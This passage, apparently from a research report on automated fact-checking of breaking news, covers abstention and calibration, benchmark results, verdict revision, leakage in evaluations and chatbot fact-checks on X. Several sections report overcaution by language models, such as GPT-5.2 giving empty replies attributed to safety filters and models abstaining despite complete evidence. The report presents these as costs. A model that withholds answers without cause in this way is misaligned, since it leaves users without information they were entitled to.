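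Expected calibration error is a common measure of how closely confidence matches accuracy. Researchers group verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If 60 verdicts have 90% confidence and 70% of those are right, while 40 verdicts have 60% confidence and 60% of those are right, the error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

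Extreme thresholds are much harder to check. A calibrated system would make two mistakes in every thousand verdicts at 99.8% confidence, so a team would need thousands of settled claims to test the Norvik threshold for "refuted", and nobody has that many settled rumours about dams. For a claim like this one, the calculation mainly helps show which assumptions a verdict depends on, and a person should make the decision.

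Language models' stated confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites earlier findings that stated confidence is often too high, and that raw confidence can become unreliable when questions come from an unfamiliar field. Breaking news is, by definition, unfamiliar to a model. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), one DeepSeek model had almost the same average confidence when it was wrong as when it was right.

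Asking a model to check its own answer helps on some questions and hurts on others. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that on a set of science questions, self-checking lowered a small Qwen model's error rate from 36.9% to 27.1% when it answered the 80% of questions it was most confident about. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, so they are probably more like rumours than the science questions are. On TruthfulQA, self-checking made two of the models worse at choosing when to answer.

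A team can use settled claims to correct a system's confidence, for example by treating a reported 90% as 70% if the system was right 70% of the time when it reported 90%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence corrected in a similar way better predicted when a model would abstain. That result does not show that models abstain on the right questions. The correction also has to hold for claims about the next event, which may differ from the settled ones.

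Conformal abstention, a statistical method for deciding when to withhold a verdict, can limit the share of all claims that receive a wrong verdict, provided that new claims resemble the ones used to set it up. Even then, a large share of the published verdicts can be wrong, because the limit is a percentage of all claims, including those the system doesn't answer. If a system answers 10 of 100 claims and gets 5 wrong, its error rate is 5% across all claims but 50% across published verdicts.

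The way researchers score models also encourages guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers simply as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". Under such scoring a guess with any chance of success beats abstaining, including when a search has failed. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering with confidence c is then

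c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when c is above t. For t = 0.8 the penalty is 4 points. The costs W = 10 and A = 2 have the same ratio, since a right verdict saves 2 compared with abstaining and a wrong one costs 8 more.

### LiveFact

LiveFact, which uses dated evidence, is the most direct test of whether models abstain at the right time. Xu and colleagues took its 737 events from the world section of Google News and collected 25,064 search results, about 34 per event. They sorted the results into three slices, ending three days before the headline's date, on that date, and three days after it.

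OpenAI's o4-mini model then read each headline with all the evidence and wrote the benchmark's 4,392 real, fake and ambiguous claims. An ambiguous claim adds something unverifiable to a real event, for example that China delayed a spacecraft's docking by 45 minutes to coincide with the evening television news. Xu and colleagues reviewed every claim at least three times and replaced any they could not agree on.

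The benchmark has two scoring modes. In classification mode, the correct label is always the final one, whichever slice of evidence the model is given. In inference mode, the correct label is the one that slice supports, so a true claim can be "ambiguous" three days before the event and "real" on the day. Only inference mode gives credit for abstaining when there is too little evidence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a high classification score before the event mostly reflects guessing, but they include those scores in the average that ranks the models, so the ranking is a poor guide for breaking news.

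A program that always answers "ambiguous" is a baseline for inference mode. In the earliest slice, 3,698 of the 4,392 claims are ambiguous, so its accuracy is 84.2%. Its F1 is 2 × 0.842 × 1 / (0.842 + 1), or 0.914, for "ambiguous" and zero for the other two labels, so its macro-F1 is 0.914/3, or 0.30. The table shows accuracy followed by macro-F1.

| Model | Three days before | Day of the event | Three days after |
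|---|---|---|---|
| Always "ambiguous" | 84.2%, 0.30 | 36.4%, 0.18 | 33.9%, 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8%, 0.61 | 71.5%, 0.70 | 71.9%, 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7%, 0.64 | 76.3%, 0.78 | 77.3%, 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7%, 0.60 | 50.2%, 0.47 | 50.1%, 0.45 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7%, 0.54 | 79.5%, 0.80 | 82.0%, 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7%, 0.34 | 66.9%, 0.62 | 69.4%, 0.64 |

None of the 18 models in the main test matched the baseline's accuracy in the earliest slice, but their macro-F1 scores are more encouraging. GPT-5.2 scored highest at 0.64, more than twice the baseline, so it must have recognised many of the 694 claims that early evidence could already settle. Every other model also scored above 0.30, except three that had never been trained to follow instructions.

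Qwen3-235B was the most accurate model on the day of the event and three days later, but it was not the best in the earliest slice, from before the event, where it mislabeled a third of the claims. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse there. Its accuracy of 23.7% means that it failed to answer "ambiguous" for at least 72% of the claims that nobody could yet settle. GPT-5.2 would be the safest choice in the table for the first hours of an event.

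Xu and colleagues measure awareness of uncertainty by subtracting a model's classification accuracy from its inference accuracy in the earliest slice. Llama 3.1 8B has the largest gap, 38 points, and they call it "uncertainty aware". But a program that always answers "ambiguous" would have a gap of about 51 points, because roughly a third of the final labels are ambiguous. A large gap can therefore come from indiscriminate caution. Llama 3.1 8B was still wrong on half of the claims after the evidence arrived.

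GPT-5.2's remaining errors were mostly cautious. Of the 1,390 claims labelled fake on the day of the event, it called 3 real and 147 ambiguous, and it returned nothing for 83, which Xu and colleagues attribute to safety filters. An empty reply is worse than "not enough evidence" because it gives the user no reason and no indication of what to wait for.

Some of the 147 "ambiguous" answers may have been right. One claim was that a senior US diplomat had privately demanded that Israel free exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. GPT-5.2 answered that the coverage did not corroborate this, and the benchmark marked the answer wrong. But the evidence consists only of page titles, source names and dates, which could hardly show that a diplomat had not made a private demand. Because o4-mini was told to write fake claims with invented details that the evidence did not support, some labels may reflect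 how a claim was generated more than what a reader could prove.

The results also may not fully carry over to real streams, which contain vague posts in many languages about small towns, because the test claims are clear English sentences about world news. The models were also given the evidence and did not have to search for it. The findings are stable within those limits, as a December 2025 edition with 4,222 claims and eight open models produced a similar pattern. In its earliest slice, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 82.8%, slightly below the 83.7% that always answering "ambiguous" would have scored.

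### When the label is rare

Systems did far worse at abstaining in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, where they had to find evidence in a store of web pages. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate score for each label, from 0 to 1. The winning system, CTU AIC, scored 0.40 on refuted claims, 0.10 on claims with not enough evidence and 0.06 on claims with conflicting evidence. Four of the seven teams scored zero on both of the last two labels, which are rarer.

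All these scores are low partly because systems must also find the reference evidence, but teams also had little incentive to predict the two rare labels. Of the 1,000 test claims, 4.2% were labelled as lacking enough evidence and 1.7% as having conflicting evidence. A team could lose at most 5.9 points by ignoring both labels, and Akhtar and colleagues report that some teams ignored them.

A small human evaluation is more informative, because the evaluators judged the evidence that each system had retrieved. When they found that evidence insufficient, the system had answered "not enough evidence" in 24% of cases and "supported" or "refuted" in 70%. The systems were therefore treating weak evidence as decisive, which is the most harmful error early in an event.

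Team EFC's system was the fastest, at seven seconds per claim, partly because it assigned the two rarer labels from the numerical similarity between claim and evidence, without using a language model. It scored zero on both labels, since a passage can closely resemble a claim without showing whether it is true.

### When caution makes a system useless

A system that always answers "not enough evidence" never publishes a wrong verdict, but it is useless. A system that abstains only occasionally can also leave claims unanswered without being more accurate on the rest. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a system built on GPT-5.4 that could answer "uncertain". It abstained on 6 of 95 claims and was right on 97.8% of the rest. The same model with plain web search answered all 95 claims and was right on 97.9%.

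Plain search and the cautious system each made two mistakes. With penalties of W = 10 per mistake and A = 2 per abstention, plain search had a total penalty of 20 and the cautious system had 32, since its six abstentions prevented no errors overall. Most of the claims concerned settled matters in fields such as science and history, so abstaining could help little. The cautious system was 97.8% accurate on the claims it answered, but plain search made the same number of mistakes without abstaining. This shows why a team should report coverage, the share of claims a system answers, alongside its accuracy on those claims.

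In NewsGuard's August 2024 audit, chatbots repeated falsehoods in response to 18 of every 100 prompts and refused to answer 31. In August 2025, they repeated falsehoods in response to 35 and refused none. The later chatbots are better only if a refusal is more than 17/31 (about 55%) as harmful as a falsehood. If a falsehood counts as 10 units of harm and a refusal as 2, the total harm per 100 prompts rose from 242 to 350.

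Waiting also does harm. *When Visibility Outpaces Verification* (2026) cites research showing that false beliefs can persist after a correction and that later corrections can be less effective than earlier ones. A rumour's fast spread doesn't necessarily justify a lower threshold, though. It raises A, but it also raises W, because a wrong verdict reaches more people. If both double, the threshold stays the same.

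The objection applies most strongly to abstentions that the evidence did not require. Pavlíček and colleagues examined 34 supported or refuted claims that their system had labelled "not enough information". For 33 of them, the model already had complete evidence, so more searching would not have helped. The model itself had abstained on 15 of these, and automatic checks had overturned its verdict on the other 18. A team can find this problem by having people read the evidence behind a sample of abstentions.

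Much of the remaining objection disappears if a "not enough evidence" verdict includes information that people can act on without knowing whether the claim is true. In the Norvik case, the system could report at 09:05 that the claim of a dam failure rests on one unverified video, that the dam authority has not commented, and that the system will check the authority's website again within two minutes. It could also link to the official flood warnings.

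### Revising a published verdict

An early verdict of "not enough evidence" is defensible only if someone revisits it. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and found none that specifies how to correct a published verdict. Automated systems largely omit this step, which fact-checking organisations do by hand dozens of times a year under a published corrections policy.

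Kekatos and colleagues suggest building on belief revision, the branch of logic that studies how to change a set of beliefs when new information contradicts it. Its classic form always accepts the new information, so in breaking news a hoax at noon could overturn a sound verdict from 11:30. A later version accepts only information that is credible enough. Kekatos and colleagues found no work that applies it to an archive of fact-checks, so its value there is untested.

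A more immediate step is to keep a record with each verdict. Kekatos and colleagues argue that a system should record which document settled the question and what would have had to be different for the verdict to change. For Norvik, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The dam at Norvik has failed |
| Time the claim is about | First day, 09:00 |
| Verdict | Refuted |
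| Issued | First day, 11:32 |
| Evidence cutoff | First day, 11:30 |
| Deciding evidence | The dam authority's statement, as saved at 11:30 |
| Earlier verdict | Not enough evidence, issued at 09:05 |
| Recheck if | The authority edits or withdraws its statement, or a first-hand source reports a failure |

The last field lets a program recheck the claim automatically. The program can monitor the authority's page for edits, search for new first-hand reports, and recheck at fixed times or when the claim suddenly spreads again. Unconfirmed claims need frequent checks during the event, but settled ones can wait until something, such as a page edit, triggers a recheck.

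Language models can help decide whether new evidence matters, but they may choose it too readily. Eldifrawi and colleagues had three models compare the original evidence for a claim with newer search results and vote on which was better. For AVeriTeC claims whose evidence seemed out of date, the majority chose the newer evidence every time. On another dataset, CoverBench, a majority chose the original evidence for at least 37 of 138 claims. Such a vote is reliable enough to alert a person, but not to replace a verdict automatically.

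Withdrawing a verdict should take less evidence than reversing it. At Norvik, a 9% chance of a breach is enough to withdraw the "refuted" verdict at 05:50, but far too low to change it to "supported".

Readers also need to see why a verdict changed. If the authority later admitted that the dam had already failed at 09:00, the verdict of "refuted" was wrong, and the page should carry a correction with the old verdict still visible. The breach on the second morning calls for a new entry instead of a correction. But someone who finds the old page that morning could conclude that the dam is safe, so that page needs a prominent note about the breach.

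When a verdict changes, the correction has to reach the places where the old verdict appeared. In April 2020, Facebook put warning labels on about 50 million pieces of COVID-19 content based on about 7,500 fact-checking articles, or roughly 6,700 labels per article (Rosen, 2020, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*). If an article turns out to be wrong, the platform has to find and change every label based on it, which is practical only if the platform stored which article each label came from.

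### Facebook's reversal on the origin of COVID-19

Facebook's changing treatment of one claim about COVID-19 shows the risk of giving a firm verdict before the evidence is settled. In *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps* (2020), the company said it sent conspiracy theories about the origin of the virus to outside fact-checkers and removed only false claims that could directly cause physical harm, such as those about cures.

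On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured" to a list of debunked claims it would remove. It dropped the claim from the list on 26 May, 107 days later, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and advice from public health experts. Lu and Setiawan date the removals to April 2020, but the dated entries in Rosen's post show that the ban on this claim began in February 2021.

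In May, Facebook's verdict moved from "refuted" to something like "not enough evidence", in the terms used here, but Facebook did not say the claim was true. The Associated Press (2021) reported rising pressure worldwide to investigate where the virus came from, including whether it came from a laboratory. A record of the February verdict could have listed the opening of a serious investigation as a reason to recheck it.

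The verdict also depends on the claim's exact wording. A virus collected in nature could escape from a laboratory, so evidence of a leak would not prove that the virus was man-made. A system that stored only "laboratory origin: false" would mix up the two claims and could not match new evidence to the verdict it affected.

A wrong removal also does more harm than a wrong label, because it hides the post and its arguments, while a label leaves them in view, where other people can challenge the label. With W = 10 and A = 2, 80% confidence would justify a label, but if W is 100 for a wrong removal, the threshold for removal is 98%. Facebook could have kept sending the claim to fact-checkers, whose "false" ratings led to warning labels and reduced distribution, instead of removing it.

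Facebook already had a way to notify people about false posts. From April 2020 it showed messages to users who had liked, commented on or reacted to harmful COVID-19 posts that it later removed. In December it replaced these with notifications that identified the post and explained why it was false. The 26 May announcement mentions no similar notice for people whose posts Facebook had removed under the abandoned rule, and no plan to restore those posts. Someone whose post was removed in March 2021 would have had to learn from the company's blog or the news that the rule no longer applied.

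## Testing a system without hindsight

A test on past claims can give a system information that nobody had when the claims were made. Researchers call this leakage, and it happens in two ways. In parametric leakage, the model learned the outcome during training. In retrieval leakage, the search returns pages published after the claim. If someone tested a system next year on the 09:00 post from Norvik, the model's training data might include the breach, or the search might find an article about it. Either way, the score would be a poor measure of how the system would have performed that morning.

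Of the pages published after a claim, the one that helps a system most is often the fact-check itself. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) showed that datasets depended heavily on such articles. For example, nobody had a reason to publish evidence against the false claim that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks until a fact-checker investigated it. In a sample of 75 false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, fact-checkers had refuted only 20 with evidence that directly contradicted the claim. For 49, they had traced the claim to its source and shown that the source was unreliable or did not support it. Every surveyed dataset of real false claims contained either evidence leaked from fact-checks or evidence too weak to settle the claims. Models trained on one of these datasets, MultiFC, relied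 on the leaked evidence.

AVeriTeC and QuanTemp++ try to keep fact-check articles out of the evidence, but hindsight can still come from the model's memory and from other pages published after the claim.

### What a model remembers

In October 2026, Lu and Setiawan tested for parametric leakage by hiding names. They asked Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized language model, whether each of 2,554 AVeriTeC claims was true, without giving it any evidence. They then replaced people, places, dates and other names with placeholders and asked again.

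| Measure | Original claims | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.640 | 0.502 |
| Recall on supported claims | 0.421 | 0.131 |
| Recall on refuted claims | 0.846 | 0.937 |

With names hidden, the model called more than nine in ten claims false. It lost about 238 correct answers on the 819 supported claims and gained about 158 on the 1,735 refuted ones. Because the gains offset most of the losses, accuracy fell by only 0.03, which understates how much the names affected the model's answers.

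Lu and Setiawan attribute most of the lost recall to memorisation, arguing that the model had recognised true claims from events in its training data. Hiding names also makes a claim harder to judge, so they repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, an older model whose training text ends in December 2017, before almost all of the claims. Its recall on supported claims rose from 0.394 to 0.686 when the names were hidden, so hiding names does not make every model more likely to answer "false".

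This control is weak, however, because GPT-2-XL was right on only 60.6% of the original claims, fewer than if it had always answered "refuted". Its results therefore show little about how a capable model handles a vague claim. Some masked claims also made no sense. In one, the masking program mistook COVID-19 for a person, leaving a claim that some country had developed a vaccine to fight somebody. A model might reject that without remembering anything about 2020. The test shows that the model's answers depended heavily on names, but it probably overstates how much of this was due to memory.

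In LiveFact, Xu and colleagues use a fairer variant. They replace names with invented ones in both the claim and the evidence ("Trump" becomes "Wannetta"). The claim can still be checked, so a model that relies on the evidence should give the same verdict as it did with the real names.

Removing such memories from a model is difficult. Lu and Setiawan trained a small classifier on Qwen3-14B's internal representation of each claim and its evidence, and measured how much information about the outcome that representation contained that was not in the evidence. Narrowing the representation from eight numbers to two lowered this leakage from 0.168 to 0.046 and macro-F1 from 0.607 to 0.577. Some leakage remained at every setting they tried. Testing on claims newer than the model is more reliable.

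### New claims that rest on old facts

A language model can sometimes fact-check a claim from memory even if the claim appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 claims that fact-checkers covered between October and December 2025. They asked six language models to write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then compared the evidence in it with the evidence in the published article. By three measures of similarity, the models already had much of the evidence for 17% to 29% of the claims. Qwen3.5-122B had the highest figure, but its cutoff is not public, so some of the claims may have been in its training data.

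One of these claims, from December 2025, was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. That happened in Scarborough in 2022. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. That claim was new, but a model could reject it because he was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30.

A live system could also use such knowledge, which was public before the claim, so using it is not hindsight. But a test full of claims that models can answer from memory overstates how well they will handle a new event. When the models could also search the web, their macro-F1 was 2 to 11 points higher on claims they could largely answer from memory than on the rest. Part of this gap may be because claims about old facts are also easier to research. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on the claims answerable from memory and GPT-5.2 on the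 rest, although the claims in each group differed by model.

A model can also mistake something new for something false, as ChatGPT did with the capture of Nicolás Maduro. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a related task, detecting invented citations in academic papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the real papers in the main test set, which mostly dated from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of real papers from 2024 and 2025. A test on old claims would miss most of these false alarms.

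### How much later pages help

To measure retrieval leakage, Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B up to five passages of AVeriTeC's evidence for each of 2,513 claims. In one condition they used only passages that they could date to the day of the claim or earlier, and in the other they set no date limit. Accuracy was 0.753 with no evidence, 0.782 with the date limit and 0.844 without it.

| Claims | Number | Earlier evidence only | No date limit | Gain |
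|---|---|---|---|---|
| With some earlier evidence | 1,152 | 0.824 | 0.855 | 3.1 points |
| With no earlier evidence found | 1,361 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 9.0 points |
| All | 2,513 | 0.782 | 0.844 | 6.3 points |

For the 1,361 claims with no earlier evidence, the model had nothing to read under the date limit, so the 9.0 points measure the value of having any evidence. For the other 46% of claims, the model had evidence in both conditions and only the dates differed, so Lu and Setiawan call the 3.1 points strict hindsight. Across the whole set, strict hindsight contributes 0.46 × 3.1, or about 1.4 of the 6.3 points, and missing evidence contributes the other 4.9.

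Missing dates make these figures uncertain. Without a date limit, only 7.7% of the passages used had a reliable date after the claim. About 60% had no usable date and may have been online before the claim, so Lu and Setiawan describe the 3.1 points as an upper bound. The true figure could still be higher, because a page first published before the claim may have been updated afterwards, and their method would count it as earlier evidence.

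On QuanTemp++, the date limit changed accuracy by only 0.05 points. When V, Prabhu and Anand (2025) built the dataset for *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, they had already restricted their searches to pages from before each claim and blocked more than 150 fact-checking domains. As a result, 91% of the passages passed Lu and Setiawan's date check, and for 70% of claims the model received exactly the same passages with and without the limit.

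That result doesn't prove that QuanTemp++ is free of hindsight. If a page changed after the claim but kept its old date, the new text would appear in both conditions. V and colleagues also wrote their search queries with the help of a language model that had been given the published fact-check, so knowledge of the answer influenced the search even if all the pages predate the claim.

### Why date filters let later pages through

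Restricting a search by date is the usual way to recreate what people could have found at the time. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited this method in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. For each question, they searched Google and DuckDuckGo for pages dated before the day it opened and collected about 100 from each search engine. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the outcome. Its ratings matched human ratings on 76% of a sample of 134 pages.

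| Result | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages with information from after the limit | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page strongly indicating the outcome | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page stating the outcome | 41% | 55% |

The later information got through in four ways:

- Publishers update pages. A database of missile launches first went online in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023, which helped answer a question from 2021.
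- Websites add current links to old articles. A 2016 article had a "related articles" box that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- Dates on pages can be wrong. One page gave its last update as 2020 but included the fact that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- Omissions can give away an outcome. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested that none had broken out.

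A second check on the dates that pages display also fails when those dates are wrong. Someone has to inspect the page's content to catch the other three kinds of leak.

El Lahib and colleagues measured how leaked pages affected forecasts using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions from 2025, the model scored 0.24 with leak-free pages, no better than with no pages. With pages that strongly indicated or stated the outcome, it scored about 0.11. That gap is larger than it would be in a typical test, because every question had a page that stated the outcome, and the model received the revealing pages without the others.

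The audit concerned forecasting, so its percentages may not apply to fact-checking. A forecasting question opens before anyone knows the outcome, whereas a claim often concerns something that has already happened, and an earlier page may legitimately settle it. But information leaks in the same ways in both. LiveFact also depends on Google's date limits, but less can leak because it collects evidence soon after each event and does not use full articles. Collecting evidence quickly seems to help. On Google, 46% of pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

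Instructing a model to ignore later events is not enough either. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) splits the reasoning behind forecasts into separate statements and measures how much each one influenced the forecast. When models without search forecast questions that had resolved before their training cutoffs, information from after the date they were told to assume still accounted for 1% to 5% of the influential reasoning. On questions too recent for the models to remember, the figure was below 1% without search and 17% to 19% with date-filtered search. Checking each statement's date and discarding late ones reduced the figure with search to between 3% and 4%.

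### A test procedure

A team can reduce both kinds of leakage by taking these steps in order:

1. Choose claims first made after the model's knowledge cutoff. This rules out most existing datasets, so the team has to collect and label new claims. It should also run the system once with search switched off, which costs little and shows how much it can answer from memory. New claims that rest on old facts will remain, and a company may not disclose its model's cutoff.

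2. Save dated copies of the evidence while the event is happening. A program stores search results and pages every few minutes, and the system under test can search only the copies made before the simulated time of the check. Storage is cheap, but collection has to begin within minutes of an event that nobody expected. A new system may also look for a page that nobody saved. El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen copies but did not test them. They also warn that using a live search engine to rank saved pages could introduce hindsight, because today's ranking reflects what later proved relevant.

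3. Block fact-checking sites. A list of domains takes little time to set up. If a fact-check was already public at the simulated time, using it is legitimate, but copying its verdict does not show that the system could have reached one itself. Blocking also removes old fact-checks that could expose a recycled video, so it is worth running the test both ways. A list of domains will not catch a newspaper article that repeats a fact-checker's conclusion.

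4. Use a chronological split for everything the team adjusts, including prompts, lists of trusted sources and the threshold for abstaining. The cost is that the newest labelled claims are unavailable for improving the system. Familiar topics and publishers can still make the test too easy.

5. Score verdicts by hours since the event, for example after 1, 3, 6, 24 and 72 hours. Each claim then needs five reference verdicts instead of one. Xu and colleagues, who use three points in time, report that expert review already limits how many claims they can release each month. People who know the ending may misjudge what the early evidence showed, so each labeller should see only the copies saved up to that hour. Even careful labels will be wrong if the team failed to save an important page.

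6. Score abstention separately. Besides coverage and accuracy on the answered claims, the team reports how often the system abstained when the evidence settled nothing. This costs almost nothing once the reference verdicts exist. It does not show whether the system gave a good reason for abstaining, or how much harm each wrong answer would have done.

7. Measure the time to a correct verdict, both from the first post and from the moment the deciding evidence appeared. At Norvik, a verdict at 11:32 came 152 minutes after the post but only two minutes after the dam authority's statement. The second figure shows how fast the system is. A replay with saved pages is cheap but misses slow websites and search outages, which appear only in a live trial.

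8. Repeat every run at least three times, and record the model version and the date. This triples the computing cost. It reveals random variation, but not a mistake that the system makes every time.

Testing 300 claims at five points in time, with three runs at each point, takes 4,500 checks. These would cost about $32 at the price of PASS-FC with GPT-4o, or $1,125 at the price of DEFAME. The 1,500 reference verdicts, one for each claim at each point, would cost far more, because they would take 250 hours of work at ten minutes each.

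Scoring by time is worth this effort because it can reverse how systems rank. The table compares three imaginary systems that check the first Norvik post at 09:05, 10:05 and 11:35 on the first day.

| System | Verdicts | Correct by the label at the end of the day | Correct by the evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | Refuted, refuted, refuted | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Always abstains | Not enough evidence all three times | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
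| Follows the evidence | Not enough evidence twice, then refuted | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

### Rolling benchmarks

Few teams can run such a test for every new model. A rolling benchmark spreads the work by releasing new test claims on a schedule, usually monthly or quarterly. *VeriTaS*, by Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), adds 1,000 claims per quarter. By early 2026 it had 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations.

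Each batch stops being a valid test as newer models train on text that covers it. The claims that He and colleagues collected from late 2025 are newer than GPT-5.2's training data, but the training data of a model trained on text up to mid-2026 could include the published fact-checks of those claims. Rothermel and colleagues say that generally only the newest quarter of VeriTaS is suitable for reliable testing. They score verdicts from −1 (false or misleading) to +1 (accurate) and report the average squared error. For models without web search, the error rose from roughly 0.6 on claims from before their training cutoffs to above 0.8 on later ones.

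Each batch also needs labels. *OKBench* (2025) notes that FreshQA, a test of changing facts, is costly to maintain because people write and update its roughly 600 questions. VeriTaS automates labelling with four language models, which read each published fact-check and convert its verdict into a score, for about $660 in fees per quarter. When sorted into three classes, these scores matched human judgements 97.5% of the time in a sample of 204 claims. *DeepFact* (2026) describes using repeated audits to correct the labels of existing items.

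Automated benchmarks still depend on fact-checkers. Only about 0.3% of the published fact-checks that VeriTaS draws on concern fully accurate claims, so language models write corrected versions of false claims to make up half of the dataset. The dataset excludes claims that nobody has fact-checked, including many of the unsettled claims that a breaking-news system must handle. The supply of published fact-checks has also shrunk since early 2025. Updates to rolling benchmarks can also stop. XFacta, a similar project, was last updated in August 2025, according to He and colleagues.

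Scores from different months are hard to compare, partly because the claims change. In the VeriTaS data, the share of claims with videos has grown, and videos are the hardest kind for almost every model. Chance matters as well. For an accuracy of a on n claims, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

If a system is tested on 1,000 claims each quarter and is 80% accurate, the 95% margin of error for a quarter's score is 2.5 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two quarters is about 3.5 points, so a system that rises from 80% to 83% may not have improved.

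The model may also have changed without a change of name. When Kim and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 through a hosted service in May 2026, it wrongly flagged 7.2% of real papers. In September, it wrongly flagged 15.4% on the same set, a difference that three runs on a single day would not have revealed.

Comparing systems on the same claims in the same week is therefore safer than comparing one system's scores across months. A team that wants to track progress can also keep a downloadable model with fixed settings and run it on every new batch of claims, using saved evidence. If that model's score drops by five points, the new claims are probably harder, and a similar drop in the score of the team's own system is no reason to think that system has become worse.

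## Use on social platforms and in newsrooms

The largest live use of automated fact-checking is on X, where anyone can tag a chatbot in a reply to ask whether a post is true, and the chatbot publicly replies with its own verdict. X also runs Community Notes, in which volunteers decide which corrections everyone sees. Newsrooms such as Full Fact use software to find claims but leave the verdicts to journalists.

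### Grok and Perplexity on X

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that users made on X between February and September 2025. The requests went to Grok, X's chatbot, and to an account run by Perplexity. They made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the claim true and the other false.

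Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time, so the bots should be measured against that figure rather than 100%.

A sample of 100 posts supports only rough conclusions. Grok's 54.5% rate has a 95% margin of error of 9.8 percentage points, so its rate on similar posts could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 64%. The 3.2-point difference between Grok and Perplexity could easily be due to chance. Renault and colleagues did find that both bots fell significantly short of the fact-checkers. They could detect this difference in a small sample because everyone rated the same posts, which removes much of the random variation. The sample is too small to show much about breaking news. If, hypothetically, 20 of the posts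 concerned events from the same day, the margin of error for those posts would be 22 points.

Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through its API, the channel for software developers, did better than the public bot. Their agreement with fact-checkers was not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. OpenAI and Google criticised Full Fact's chatbot test for using developer channels, but in Grok's case the API gave better results. A team should therefore test the exact version that the public will use.

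### Effects on beliefs

In a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants knew which bot had written a fact-check, their response depended on their political party for Grok but not for Perplexity. People who ask Grok for fact-checks are also much more likely to be Republicans, while those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats.

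*As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a warning-label study with over 14,000 participants. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Even among people with little trust in fact-checkers, sharing fell by more than 16%.

These effects are only useful if the verdict is right. A language model's fact-check can also lower belief in true headlines it wrongly labels false, and raise belief in dubious headlines when its verdict is uncertain. The second effect is a problem for breaking news, where "not enough evidence" is often the right verdict. Some readers may take that verdict to mean the claim is probably true, so a team should test the wording on readers before an event.

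### Speed and reach

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 posts that invoked Grok between March and May 2025, along with Grok's replies. About 18% of the posts asked Grok to verify something, and another 37% asked for information. They did not measure the accuracy of the replies.

Grok took a median of 2.7 minutes to reply, but people who asked it to verify something typically did so about six hours after the post appeared. A rumour's first burst of reposts has usually ended by then. Grok's replies also reach few people. The median reply had 44 impressions (the number of times X displayed it) and no likes, replies or reposts, so it mostly informs the person who asked.

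Few of these posts receive a Community Note. Of the 69,157 posts that people asked Grok about, 4.9% had at least one proposed note, and raters found only 18.8% of those notes helpful enough to display. When a note appeared, someone had asked Grok first in 85.7% of cases. The median delay between a post and its first displayed note was 21 hours, so Grok's answer may be the only check available for most of a day.

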